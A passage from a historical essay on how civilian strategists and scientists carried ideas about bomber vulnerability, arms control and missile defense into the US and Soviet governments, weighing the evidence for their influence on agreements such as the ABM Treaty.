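| Warheads need locks (RAND, 1958) | 4 years (1962) | At least 4 years | Unclear | 13 years (1971, general pledge) |
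| Rivals should jointly stop proliferation (Irish proposal, 1958) | 7 years (1965) | Unclear | 6 to 8 years (1964–66) | 10 years (1968) |
| Vulnerable bombers invite attack (RAND, 1954) | 7 years (1961) | Unclear | About 10 years (silos and submarines) | 36 years (1990 joint statement) |
| Missile defense can feed the arms race (scientists' papers, 1964) | 3 years (1967, defense secretary) | About 3 years | 4 to 8 years, disputed | 8 years (1972) |

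Ideas took a median of five years to gain acceptance in the experts' own government and ten to shape an agreement. Five cases are too few for much statistical analysis, and several of the dates are judgment calls. For example, the defense secretary accepted the case against missile defense years before his government as a whole did.

The choice of starting point matters even more. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government that wind would spread the radioactivity from an atomic bomb and kill civilians. Counted from that warning, the test ban took 23 years instead of nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 22 years from the 1946 report, ten from the Irish proposal and four from the start of the talks in 1964. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* describes a project that dates the search for common nuclear rules from 1956,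 as reactor sales climbed. By that count, the treaty would have taken twelve years.

The delay is probably most fairly measured from the first statement clear enough for a government to act on. Frisch and Peierls's description of the hazard is too early a starting point for the test ban, which nobody could have proposed before there were tests. Measuring from the start of talks would leave out most of the learning, because governments seldom open talks on an idea they have never considered.

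The table is also biased toward success, because every idea in it eventually led to some kind of agreement. In the 1950s, many scientists wanted a ban on all nuclear tests. Governments opened a treaty to ban them for signature in 1996, but it has never entered into force. A fair average would include such ideas and would therefore be longer.

### Whether new nuclear states grow more cautious

Another way to measure learning is to see whether countries' behavior changes the longer they have nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, used several statistical models to study militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force against each other. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond in kind to military challenges, and their opponents were more likely to respond in kind to challenges from them, but both effects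 reversed over time.

That fits the idea that governments learn caution, but so few states have had nuclear weapons that each one's history strongly affects the result. An older nuclear power may also simply have better-protected forces, or opponents who have learned to leave it alone.

Michael Cohen's *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015) proposes that leaders of new nuclear powers try to change the status quo, come close to nuclear war and become afraid. They then take fewer risks because they think they have some control over whether war comes. Cohen developed the idea in a 2017 book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace*. If he is right, the timing of the first real scare matters more than the number of years since the first bomb. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for 13 years when the Cuban missile crisis began. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999,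 only a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan did not simply grow more cautious over time. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014) found that the two governments drew different and exaggerated lessons from their military standoff of 2001–02. India concluded that a long mobilization could force changes in Pakistani policy, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilization and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Both made a serious effort at peace from 2003, until the 2008 terrorist attacks on Mumbai destroyed much of the trust it had built. The United States had helped defuse nearly every crisis between them, so it is hard to tell how much restraint they had learned on their own.

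They did learn in some areas. Pakistan studied American, British and French arrangements when it designed its own nuclear command system, according to Salik (2015). He also describes a case of "unlearning." Pakistan had concluded from the Cold War that short-range battlefield nuclear weapons were destabilizing and had avoided them, but in 2011 it decided to develop them. In May 2025, 27 years after the tests, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days.

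### Experiments on how officials update

Economists have tested how officials respond to research on subjects more ordinary than nuclear weapons. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs when they saw them. They also valued studies with larger samples more highly.

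In the second experiment, the economists told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, these mayors' municipalities were ten percentage points more likely to be using such letters than those whose mayors weren't told. Because the mayors were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that the research itself changed policy. But an effect of that size also means that learning about a cheap and effective policy made no difference in most places.

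Nuclear ideas were harder to adopt than policies a city can try on its own. A mayor can send letters asking people to pay and soon see whether they do. Officials considering nuclear ideas had to consult the air force and could not test a theory of deterrence that way, and the experts often disagreed.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers, development practitioners and researchers revise their beliefs. At workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, they asked participants to predict the effects of aid programs, showed them evidence and asked again. Participants tended to respond more to good news about a program than to bad news, and they gave too little weight to how uncertain the results were. If defense officials are similar, they would have been slowest to accept bad news such as RAND's finding in the 1950s that forces they had already paid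 for might not survive an attack.

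## How civilian strategists brought arms control into the US government

In 1951 Air Force planners asked RAND about protecting and basing bombers, and RAND's answers were bad news. Ten years later, two economists who had worked on those answers held senior posts in the Pentagon. Taking office is one of the most direct ways for experts to bring an idea into government, but they still have to win arguments there. Historians disagree about whether these two changed policy or mostly supplied reasons for what politicians had already chosen.

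### The bomber studies

In the early 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which would have bombed the Soviet Union in a war, was coming to rely on the B-47. This jet could attack targets about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its bombers at 30 American bases in peacetime and to use about 70 bases overseas once a war began.

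In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared this plan with four alternatives for the years 1956 to 1961. The bombers could operate from bases near the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, or from the United States, refueling either in the air from tankers or on the ground at an overseas base. The team estimated how much it would cost to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets with each system, including the cost of tankers and of bombers lost to Soviet fighters or on the ground.

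Extending bombers' range with tankers was expensive. Compared with a system limited to targets 1,750 nautical miles away, one that could reach 3,600 cost three times as much, and one that could reach 5,200 cost ten times as much. Equipping an overseas base to refuel bombers added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. In one comparison, a campaign that relied on tankers cost more than three times as much as one that refueled bombers on the ground.

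Stationing bombers overseas avoided most of the cost of distance but made them easy targets. Most of the planned bases were near the sea, and crews would have too little warning to get the aircraft away. The forward bases would do better than the tanker system if the Soviet Union committed 30 atomic bombs to attacking the bombers, but they would lose that advantage at 120 bombs. A bomber that landed near Soviet territory just to refuel would be on the ground for two or three hours, and the enemy would have to guess which base it was using.

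The team estimated that an attack with 120 bombs could also destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers based in the United States, but less than 20 percent if they had adequate warning. It recommended keeping them in the United States, refueling them overseas and evacuating them at the first sign of attack. Unidentified aircraft on radar would trigger the evacuation automatically, at a threshold low enough to give crews two or three practices a year. The team also wanted to separate the evacuation plan from the attack plan, so that crews could save the bombers without starting a war.

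The background section of RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) describes how this work reached the Air Force. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked RAND to speed it up in 1952. RAND finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed it extensively at headquarters and several commands. An Air Staff committee wrote its own analysis that September. By the time the full report appeared in April 1954, the Air Force was already moving toward the system the report recommended.

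The seven-year lag given earlier for this idea ends in 1961, when President Kennedy adopted the principle, so it overstates how long the Air Force took to act. But Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile, and the Air Force might have made some of them without RAND.

Evacuation would not save bombers from missiles. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be useless against a weapon that arrived with essentially no warning. RAND's 1956 report therefore added shelters to its list of some fifty measures. It put their cost at about 5 percent of planned spending on the Strategic Air Command and its defense.

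The report also described an attack that RAND thought the Soviet Union could make that year. In it, 148 bombers fly in at night, at a little over 1,000 feet, along routes that mostly avoid American radar. Between three and eight head for each target, so that at least one should get through. After allowing for breakdowns, navigation errors and American fighters, RAND expected 102 bombs to explode and 95 percent of the American aircraft to be lost. Official war games had given more comforting results, partly because their designers fixed the amount of warning in advance instead of letting the enemy try to reduce it.

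RAND concluded in a report that a large but unprotected force would invite an attack. It added that both sides could protect their forces, but did not say that Americans should be glad if the Soviet Union protected its own.

### A shared interest in secure forces

Between 1958 and 1961, several civilian writers argued that Americans would be safer if Soviet missiles were also safe from attack. This gave the two enemies something to cooperate about, even if they agreed on nothing else.

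Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the point in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They held that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, in spending less on the arms race, and in limiting the violence if war comes anyway. They also anticipated the objection that weapons are only a symptom of political conflict. They accepted that conflicts produce weapons, but argued that the weapons then add to both sides' fears. Eric Edelman, a former American diplomat, discusses the book in a 2021 essay for CSBA, a defense research organization in Washington.

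Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in the same year. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he, Schelling and Halperin all thought negotiators could build a stable balance of terror by restricting large, accurate missiles and missile defenses. Bull was unsentimental about the common interest behind such agreements. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) quotes his later remark that the treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s helped both superpowers keep "the existing distribution of power."

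These ideas had forerunners, including a group of articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1956. But they reached a much larger audience in the fall of 1960, when *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted an issue to arms control. An enlarged edition, published early in 1961, sold better than any earlier specialized work of its kind. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, notes that it sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies and went into a second.

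### From advisory committees to the Pentagon

Scientists reached the White House before the economists. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower made James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology his science adviser and gave him a committee. Its first 18 members included the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi and the engineer Jerome Wiesner.

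Wiesner had just been staff director of the Gaither study, a review of American defenses. He later wrote that its conclusions convinced him that Americans could not really be protected in a global nuclear war. He believed that no amount of defense spending would prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was willing to match American efforts. He became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. This is a fairly clear case of someone learning from evidence and then taking the new belief into office, though the account is his own.

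In August 1958 the government set up the Committee of Principals to coordinate arms control policy. The secretary of state chaired it, and the other members were the secretary of defense, the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and the president's science adviser. Scientists now had a regular representative among the officials who settled the American position. Some American scientists also met Soviet experts in Geneva that summer to discuss how to detect nuclear tests.

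Eisenhower understood without scientists' help that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. He said "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." His administration had also considered arms control before a theory of it existed. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, had drawn up plans for aerial inspection, a nuclear freeze and reductions. But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state until 1959, supported arms control only if the concessions were acceptable and it raised American prestige.

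The economists arrived with Robert McNamara, whom Kennedy appointed secretary of defense in 1961. The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 had given the secretary new power over the armed services. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* describes how McNamara saw this power as the means for a bureaucratic revolution. He made Charles Hitch of RAND his comptroller, in charge of the budget, and filled other posts with young analysts whom the press called the "Whiz Kids."

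In 1962 Time's *The Pentagon's Whiz Kids* profiled several of them. Alain Enthoven, 31, had helped direct a major RAND study of the Strategic Air Command. As deputy comptroller for systems analysis, he now prepared the calculations behind many defense decisions. Henry Rowen, 36, who had co-written the 1954 basing study, was a deputy assistant secretary who planned long-term strategy. Harold Brown, 34, a physicist who had worked on nuclear explosives at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, ran defense research and engineering.

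Also in 1961, Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its staff worked on where the United States and the Soviet Union might cooperate, while the Pentagon already had thousands of people working on how to compete with the Soviets.

Much of the government's learning in these years came from replacing people. Enthoven and Rowen already held their beliefs when they entered the Pentagon, so they did not have to change their minds. This resembles Farkas's model, in which a group's policy changes as members with different views gain influence. When a government learns this way, the learning lag depends partly on when elections are held.

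### One community or several?

Adler regards these people as an epistemic community. He uses a fuller version of Haas's definition, with four parts:

- *Shared values.* Members have similar beliefs about what is good for people. The arms controllers wanted to prevent nuclear war without giving up deterrence.
- *Shared causal beliefs.* They agree about what leads to what, for example that vulnerable forces invite attack.
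- *Shared tests of validity.* They agree on how to tell good knowledge from bad. Many of the strategists trusted quantitative analysis and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.
- *A common policy project.* They want to put their knowledge to the same use, in this case to build secure retaliatory forces and negotiate limits on dangerous weapons.

The strategists fit this definition least well in their tests of validity. RAND could calculate how many bombers an attack would destroy, but nobody could test by experiment whether safer Soviet missiles would make Soviet leaders less likely to fire them. Adler argues that the experts gained influence because leaders had never seen a war between nuclear powers. Leaders therefore based their expectations on abstract theories and models, which seemed scientific.

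He also concedes that the community was several factions with some common ground. Scientists who preferred disarmament accepted arms control as a temporary measure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* places Donald Brennan, who edited the book version of the *Daedalus* issue, among the thinkers who wanted agreements to give the United States an advantage.

The recruits of 1961 brought the Pentagon the idea of counterforce, or targeting enemy forces, which fits badly with stability. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Enthoven and Hitch arranged for the RAND analyst William Kaufmann to brief McNamara about it on February 10, 1961. In June 1962 McNamara announced a "no-city" strategy, parts of which came from Rowen. If the Soviet Union attacked, the United States would concentrate its retaliation on military targets and try to spare cities. This strategy called for the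 kind of missiles that are also useful in a first strike, though it sounds more humane than threatening cities.

Adler describes the spread of arms control as a kind of evolution. In *innovation*, experts develop a new idea, as the strategists had done by 1961. In *selection*, a government prefers it to rival ideas and adopts it. In *diffusion*, the idea spreads to other countries, as when Soviet scientists and officials took up parts of arms control during the 1960s. In *retention*, institutions preserve the idea, as the ABM Treaty did from 1972. The model usefully separates having a good idea from getting a government to choose it, but it does not show that the American government selected arms control because of the experts' arguments.

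### Were the theorists only supplying reasons?

In *Blind Oracles*, the historian Bruce Kuklick doubts that the strategists had much influence. He argues that the intellectuals who most affected American strategy, such as Henry Kissinger, understood how politics and power shape policy, while other brilliant thinkers often played a minor role. At best, these others provided a rationale for policies that leaders had adopted for political reasons. Edelman similarly argues that arms control itself often ratified weapons programs that officials on both sides wanted anyway.

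Military resistance gives some support to both sides of this argument. Most senior officers found the new theories "odd," according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. The theories seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet forces and perhaps should not defend its own cities. An Air Force officer complained to Time that Brown was "awfully cocky and sure of himself." The officer had clashed with Brown over the RS-70, a bomber program that the new officials had derailed. An Air Force planner said that the military yelled whenever Rowen touched a sensitive nerve, but that he always knew what he was talking about. Officers would probably not have complained so much about people who only wrote justifications.

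But the recruits did not control everything. From about 1963 McNamara favored a doctrine called assured destruction, under which the United States needed enough weapons left after an attack to devastate the Soviet Union. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he never changed the war plan to match it. If so, the doctrine shaped arguments over how many weapons to buy, but not the military's plan for using them.

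The missile build-up is harder for admirers of the strategists to explain. Officials who knew the theory approved around a thousand Minuteman missiles, far more than the Soviet Union then had of comparable weapons. In December 1963 Kermit Gordon, the budget director, sent President Johnson estimates of what forces of different sizes could do to the Soviet Union by 1969. The figures come from *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* and include the effects of other American weapons:

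| Minuteman missiles | Soviet deaths, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Soviet deaths, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 million (50%) | 57% | 40 million (17%) | 30% |
| 950 | 158 million (69%) | 82% | 66 million (29%) | 50% |
| 1,200 | 164 million (71%) | 89% | 73 million (32%) | 53% |
| 1,400 | 165 million (72%) | 90% | 75 million (33%) | 54% |

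Enthoven and a colleague, K. Wayne Smith, later explained how much destruction officials thought was enough. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their book gives the standard as 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and calls it a judgment by the secretary of defense. In Gordon's expected case, the United States would have met that standard without any Minuteman missiles. In the pessimistic case, 950 missiles just met it, and another 450 added only four percentage points of industrial damage. The close match at 950 raises the question of whether officials fitted the standard to the force they already planned.

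They had other reasons for wanting more missiles. One official assessment, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, found that having 1,200 Minuteman missiles instead of 950 would, on favorable assumptions, reduce American casualties from 84.5 million to 81 million. That benefit depended on hitting Soviet forces before they could attack, and the stability theorists did not want Soviet leaders to fear such a strike.

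Politics probably mattered at least as much. Gordon wrote that further additions to the strategic forces would soon serve no useful purpose, and that Congress and the public might now accept a slower build-up if the president strongly supported it. According to Cameron, Kennedy had realized by the summer of 1963 that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit Soviet retaliation. He still treated nuclear superiority as important, because it reassured West Germany and critics at home. McNamara told the Senate that the test ban treaty could increase the American lead. Kennedy had apparently learned something about nuclear war, but he kept adding missiles, so on that point the change falls short of government learning.

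Part of the build-up was compatible with the theory. Schelling had never claimed that fewer weapons were always safer, and missiles in hardened silos were less vulnerable than bombers on open runways. In 1959 RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* called for more hardened missiles, sooner than the government planned. According to PopMatters' *The Missile Next Door*, an extract from a history of the Minuteman, the Air Force wanted thousands of missiles in 1960 and promoted them with advertisements and publicity tours. A thousand was restrained compared with those plans, and calculations like those in Gordon's table gave officials a reason to stop there.

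Kuklick therefore seems mostly right about how many missiles the United States built, but less right about what kind. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing weapons. He was not a neutral judge of his own influence, and the Minuteman and the Polaris submarine missile were both in development before Kennedy took office. Still, the Air Force had applied much of the same reasoning to its bombers in the 1950s, when few politicians were paying attention to where it kept them.

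## How scientists carried the case against missile defense to Moscow

Civilian strategists could change American policy by taking jobs in government. They had no such way into the Soviet government, which was building missile defenses around Moscow and made its decisions in secret. But some American scientists knew Soviet colleagues who advised that government, and from 1963 they tried to talk those colleagues out of missile defense. Several scholars credit these conversations with helping to produce the ABM Treaty. There is fairly good evidence of what happened at the meetings, but much less of what happened in the Kremlin.

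### Pugwash and its Soviet delegates

In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meeting followed a 1955 appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein against nuclear war, and Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for it. It grew into a regular series of conferences. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the first one as a rare channel between scientists from East and West, and the later ones as a forum for unofficial, or Track II, talks.

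The Soviet delegates attended with their government's permission and under its supervision. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped run the conferences for decades, recalled in an interview that the first Soviet delegation leader, a chemist named Topchiev, spoke through a translator who changed what he said (Spencer 1994, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*). An American editor who had grown up in St. Petersburg noticed the changes, and Rotblat took the translator for a KGB man. In 1973 another presumed KGB man made Vasily Emelyanov, a senior atomic energy official, withdraw his name from a statement he had already signed.

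Other delegates spoke freely, including Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion program. Rotblat suspected that the government let them come because it wanted a real debate and knew the West would ignore a delegation of party hacks.

So the delegation largely acted for the state, though some of its members were independent. This was useful to the Americans, because a dissident might have agreed with them sooner but could not have passed their argument on to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

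### Half a theory at Dubrovnik

Jack Ruina, an engineer, ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency and was responsible for making American missile defenses work. On the day before Thanksgiving in 1961, he explained to President Kennedy what the Army's Nike Zeus system could and could not do. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he recalls first hearing about a possible agreement not to build missile defenses at about that time, from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner asked, half in jest, why the United States didn't just tell the Soviets not to build them, so that it wouldn't have to either.

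A treaty seemed so unlikely that Ruina considered a tacit understanding instead, in which each side would signal restraint. He wrote a four-page paper on the idea. His boss, Harold Brown, was intrigued but did not think it would succeed. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric liked it, but little had come of it by the time Ruina left the Pentagon in the summer of 1963.

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann had meanwhile studied the defense of cities for the government. In *Woods Hole; working on classified problems*, he says he concluded that both countries would be safer without such defenses. His report was so highly classified that very few people read it, and he thought it had little influence.

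Soviet scientists heard a version of the argument in September 1963, at a Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia. According to letters between Dyson and Meselson (1963), the Soviet delegates startled the Americans by proposing that each superpower keep a minimal deterrent during general disarmament, made up of a few long-range missiles and missile defenses for its cities. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its newsletter that its conferences had inspired the Soviet government's proposal for a minimum deterrent. If so, Soviet experts had accepted half of the theory, that a small retaliatory force could keep the peace, but they also wanted to shield cities from it.

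Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, wrote a short paper warning that Soviet defenses might provoke the United States into "a very undesirable response." Artsimovich was delighted with it. He said pure scientists would accept the point at once, but it would be hard to persuade ordinary people, who want to protect their homes and families, not to spend money on defenses. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose analysis Meselson had used, told him that a mutual ban seemed impossible, though not undesirable.

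### The arithmetic of missile defense

Ruina, Gell-Mann and Carl Kaysen, who had recently left a senior White House post, made the case more fully at the next conference, in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. They argued that missile defenses would be expensive, speed up the arms race and increase the danger of war.

The case against missile defense went against the experience of the Second World War. Ruina estimated that in the Battle of Britain the defenders shot down about eight to ten percent of the German aircraft on each raid. That was enough, because a bomber lasted only ten to thirteen raids and could not do much damage on any of them. But if a hundred bombers each carry a hydrogen bomb and the defense stops 99, the remaining one still destroys a city.

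Ballistic missiles made defense even harder, and trying to defend against them could backfire. Suppose a country faces a rival with 200 warheads and builds 150 interceptors around its cities. Each interceptor has an even chance of stopping the warhead it is fired at. If the rival fires everything, the interceptors stop about 75 warheads, so about 125 get through instead of 200.

But the rival can't test the interceptors, so it has to allow for the possibility that they never miss. To be sure that 200 warheads still arrive, it builds another 150. American analysts once thought that a large Soviet rocket might carry thirty warheads, in which case five more rockets would be enough. If the interceptors work no better than before, they stop 75 of the 350 warheads and 275 get through, which is 75 more than if the country had built no defense.

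Decoys were even cheaper. According to Ruina, a rather good one weighed only a pound or two, so a missile with 200 pounds of spare payload could carry a hundred or more. A defense that could not tell them from warheads would soon run out of interceptors.

The same example shows how much a defense can add to the temptation to strike first. Go back to the point at which the rival still has 200 single-warhead missiles, and suppose that a surprise attack would destroy three-quarters of them on the ground. The attacker can then fire three interceptors at each of the 50 that survive. Each warhead gets past all three with probability (1/2)³, or one in eight. The number of warheads that reach the country is therefore:

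| | The rival fires first | The country fires first |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 200 | 50 |
| 150 interceptors | 125 | About 6 |

Even if its surprise attack goes well, the country can expect some 50 nuclear explosions in return if it has no missile defense, but can hope for about six if it has one. Six explosions would still be a catastrophe, but a leader who was sure that war was coming might choose them over 125. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to launch its missiles before it loses them.

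The example overstates how well the defense would work, because it assumes that every interceptor can protect every city, while a real attacker could concentrate on one place. Overconfidence in the defense would also be dangerous, since a leader might attack while counting on protection that did not work.

Supporters of missile defense calculated that a system costing perhaps $20 billion might save ten or twenty million American lives, and asked whether that wasn't worth the money. Ruina admitted that this was hard to answer. He thought their figures assumed that the Soviet Union would do nothing in response, while his own argument assumed that it would build more missiles. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how Soviet leaders would behave, which was a good reason to discuss the question with Soviet scientists.

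### From "completely crazy" to "not so crazy"

The physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet delegation at Udaipur. Ruina remembered that the delegates said the interpreter must have made a mistake and asked to see the proposal in writing. He wrote it out that night with help from Gell-Mann. The Soviet scientists then told them that the logic was strange but intriguing, and that the proposal made no sense politically.

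In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, Gell-Mann remembers Millionshchikov giving a blunter answer over breakfast beside a lake. He quoted Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in modern physics has to be crazy, and said that the Americans' paper amply met this requirement. He said people in Moscow were always asking him what Soviet science could do to protect them from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly when he added that if the government refused to defend these people, it would not get "a single vote at the next election."

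That summer Gell-Mann attended a physics conference at Dubna, north of Moscow. In *Millionshchikov's message to me*, he describes seeing a portly man go from table to table in the cafeteria, looking for someone. It was Millionshchikov, who had no part in the conference. He asked whether Gell-Mann remembered what he had said about the paper in India. Then he said, "Well, it's not so crazy," and left.

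Gell-Mann believed that the man had come to Dubna only to deliver this message. Although the man had apparently thought the matter over and changed his mind, he may have been speaking for someone else. If so, the story is better evidence of official interest than of one man's change of mind.

American officials had also raised the subject by then. *On Libya Antimissile defense*, a Soviet diplomat's memoir (Timerbaev, 2023), dates what seems to have been the first official approach to January 16, 1964, when William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara spoke to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Ruina probably knew nothing about this meeting, because he believed that his government was not yet involved when he spoke at Udaipur. Millionshchikov could have learned of Washington's interest at any time before the summer, and that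 alone would have made the proposal look less crazy, whatever he thought of the reasoning.

Rotblat watched Millionshchikov for longer and thought that the argument itself had persuaded him. At Udaipur, Millionshchikov listened and defended Soviet policy. At a later conference in Venice, he asked detailed questions about how defenses would affect the arms race. Rotblat concluded that he was gathering answers to give the generals at home, and said, "In Russia he took our position." But Rotblat saw only what happened at the conferences, and he was speaking some thirty years later and put Udaipur in the wrong year.

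### The Doty group in Moscow

Pugwash also led to a smaller series of private meetings, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group. Millionshchikov led the Soviet side and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side. Ruina recalled that the group met about once a year and always had missile defense high on its agenda. At one meeting in 1966 or 1967, Artsimovich gave a talk on dangerous new weapons and slipped missile defenses into the list. The Americans took this as a breakthrough. But Artsimovich had already understood the argument against missile defense at Dubrovnik, so he probably just felt able to say more by then.

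The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* is the American record of the group's meeting in Moscow from December 28 to 30, 1967. The seven Americans included Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a professor. Doty began by regretting that the two sides had not kept in close contact for the past three years, so the persuasion may have been less continuous than Ruina remembered. He told the Soviet scientists that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's and that it had good contacts in the administration, though its members spoke as individuals.

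The Soviet hosts no longer treated limits on missile defense as absurd. They proposed an agenda that included ways of reducing such defenses and "keeping them thin." Ruina recalled them saying several times that the Americans' message was getting through.

One of the people it reached was Alexander Shchukin, whom the American record describes only as an academician from a Leningrad institute. According to Timerbaev, he was one of the main ideologists of the Soviet missile defense program and led the scientific council of the commission that ran the arms industry. At the meeting he asked whether the Americans meant that missile defense had triggered MIRVs. George Rathjens, an American arms control specialist, answered that it had, and that the United States was perhaps overreacting. Such a reaction had been predicted at Udaipur and was now under way.

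Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist, asked more shrewdly why Americans now objected to Soviet missiles on mobile launchers, after praising their own Polaris submarines for years because an enemy could not destroy them. Rathjens replied that the United States could count submarines as they were built, but mobile missiles were harder to see. Kapitsa was applying the theory of the second strike to a new case, which is a good sign that he understood it, though he may also have enjoyed pointing out an American inconsistency.

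Wiesner explained that the argument depended on how many weapons each country had. If both had abolished their nuclear missiles, defenses might be reassuring, because they could deal with a few missiles built in secret. If each kept one or two hundred, defenses would be extremely unsettling. He was directly answering the Soviet proposal at Dubrovnik.

The Americans had also changed their position. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet participant, was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as the Soviet side had long wanted. He said they had talked very differently at Udaipur. Wiesner agreed to proceed on that basis.

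The Vietnam War still divided the two sides. Kapitsa called it a great gulf between them, and Millionshchikov said he could not imagine any arms agreement while one side was following a course that might end in a military confrontation.

### What reached the Soviet leaders

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case for the scientists' influence in his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Abrams (2001), in a review, summarizes the book as arguing that networks outside government were credible enough to get a hearing for their ideas, even in the Soviet Union. Scientists' access to Soviet leaders is an important part of the explanation. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) argues that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. Millionshchikov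 also presided over a Soviet legislature, and Rotblat thought he was close to the center of government.

Evangelista found a draft memorandum that Millionshchikov wrote for the Academy's leadership in September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty. In it, Millionshchikov described Pugwash as a place where well-informed people talk and then unofficially brief the responsible government bodies. He also credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. He was defending fifteen years of foreign conferences to his colleagues, so he had good reason to overstate Pugwash's influence.

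The most detailed account of how the idea moved through the Soviet government comes from Timerbaev, then a young official at the Foreign Ministry. His superior, Kirill Novikov, told him to collect every American approach about missile defense, including those to Soviet scientists at Pugwash. In late 1965 or early 1966, the two men asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to propose that the Politburo order a full review. Gromyko understood the point immediately. He crossed out the three-month deadline in the draft and had the draft sent on.

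Shchukin then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, with some sarcasm, "how can one forbid defense?" Even so, on March 18, 1966, the government told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about limiting missile defenses together with offensive weapons.

This shows that the Pugwash conversations reached the people who prepared decisions. They also look less important, though, because they were only part of a file that included approaches from American officials. According to Timerbaev, Novikov already believed that an effective defense was practically impossible and that trying to build one would provoke the other side. Timerbaev does not attribute these beliefs to scientists.

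### How strong the evidence is

The meetings fairly clearly changed the mind of at least one important person, Millionshchikov. Gell-Mann and Rotblat each describe his shift, and the Soviet agenda of 1967 fits their accounts. The evidence that the meetings converted anyone else is weaker. Artsimovich needed little persuading, and Shchukin was still scornful in 1966, two years after Udaipur.

It is less certain whether Millionshchikov would have changed his mind without the meetings. Soviet experts could follow the American debate in print, and Novikov's example suggests that some officials could work out the main points without attending a conference. But at the meetings Soviet scientists could raise objections and hear answers from people like Ruina, who had spent years trying to build a defense and had no obvious reason to belittle it. I consider the evidence moderate. The meetings probably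 sped up the change, but nobody can say by how much.

There is good evidence that reports of the discussions reached the government, but very little evidence of what the scientists advised. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government, but the only source he gives is a footnote in a book by another author. Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant documents are still classified and that informal diplomacy is hard to assess even without that problem. The lack of archival evidence is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that the scientists influenced their government, and it doesn't support the claim that they did.

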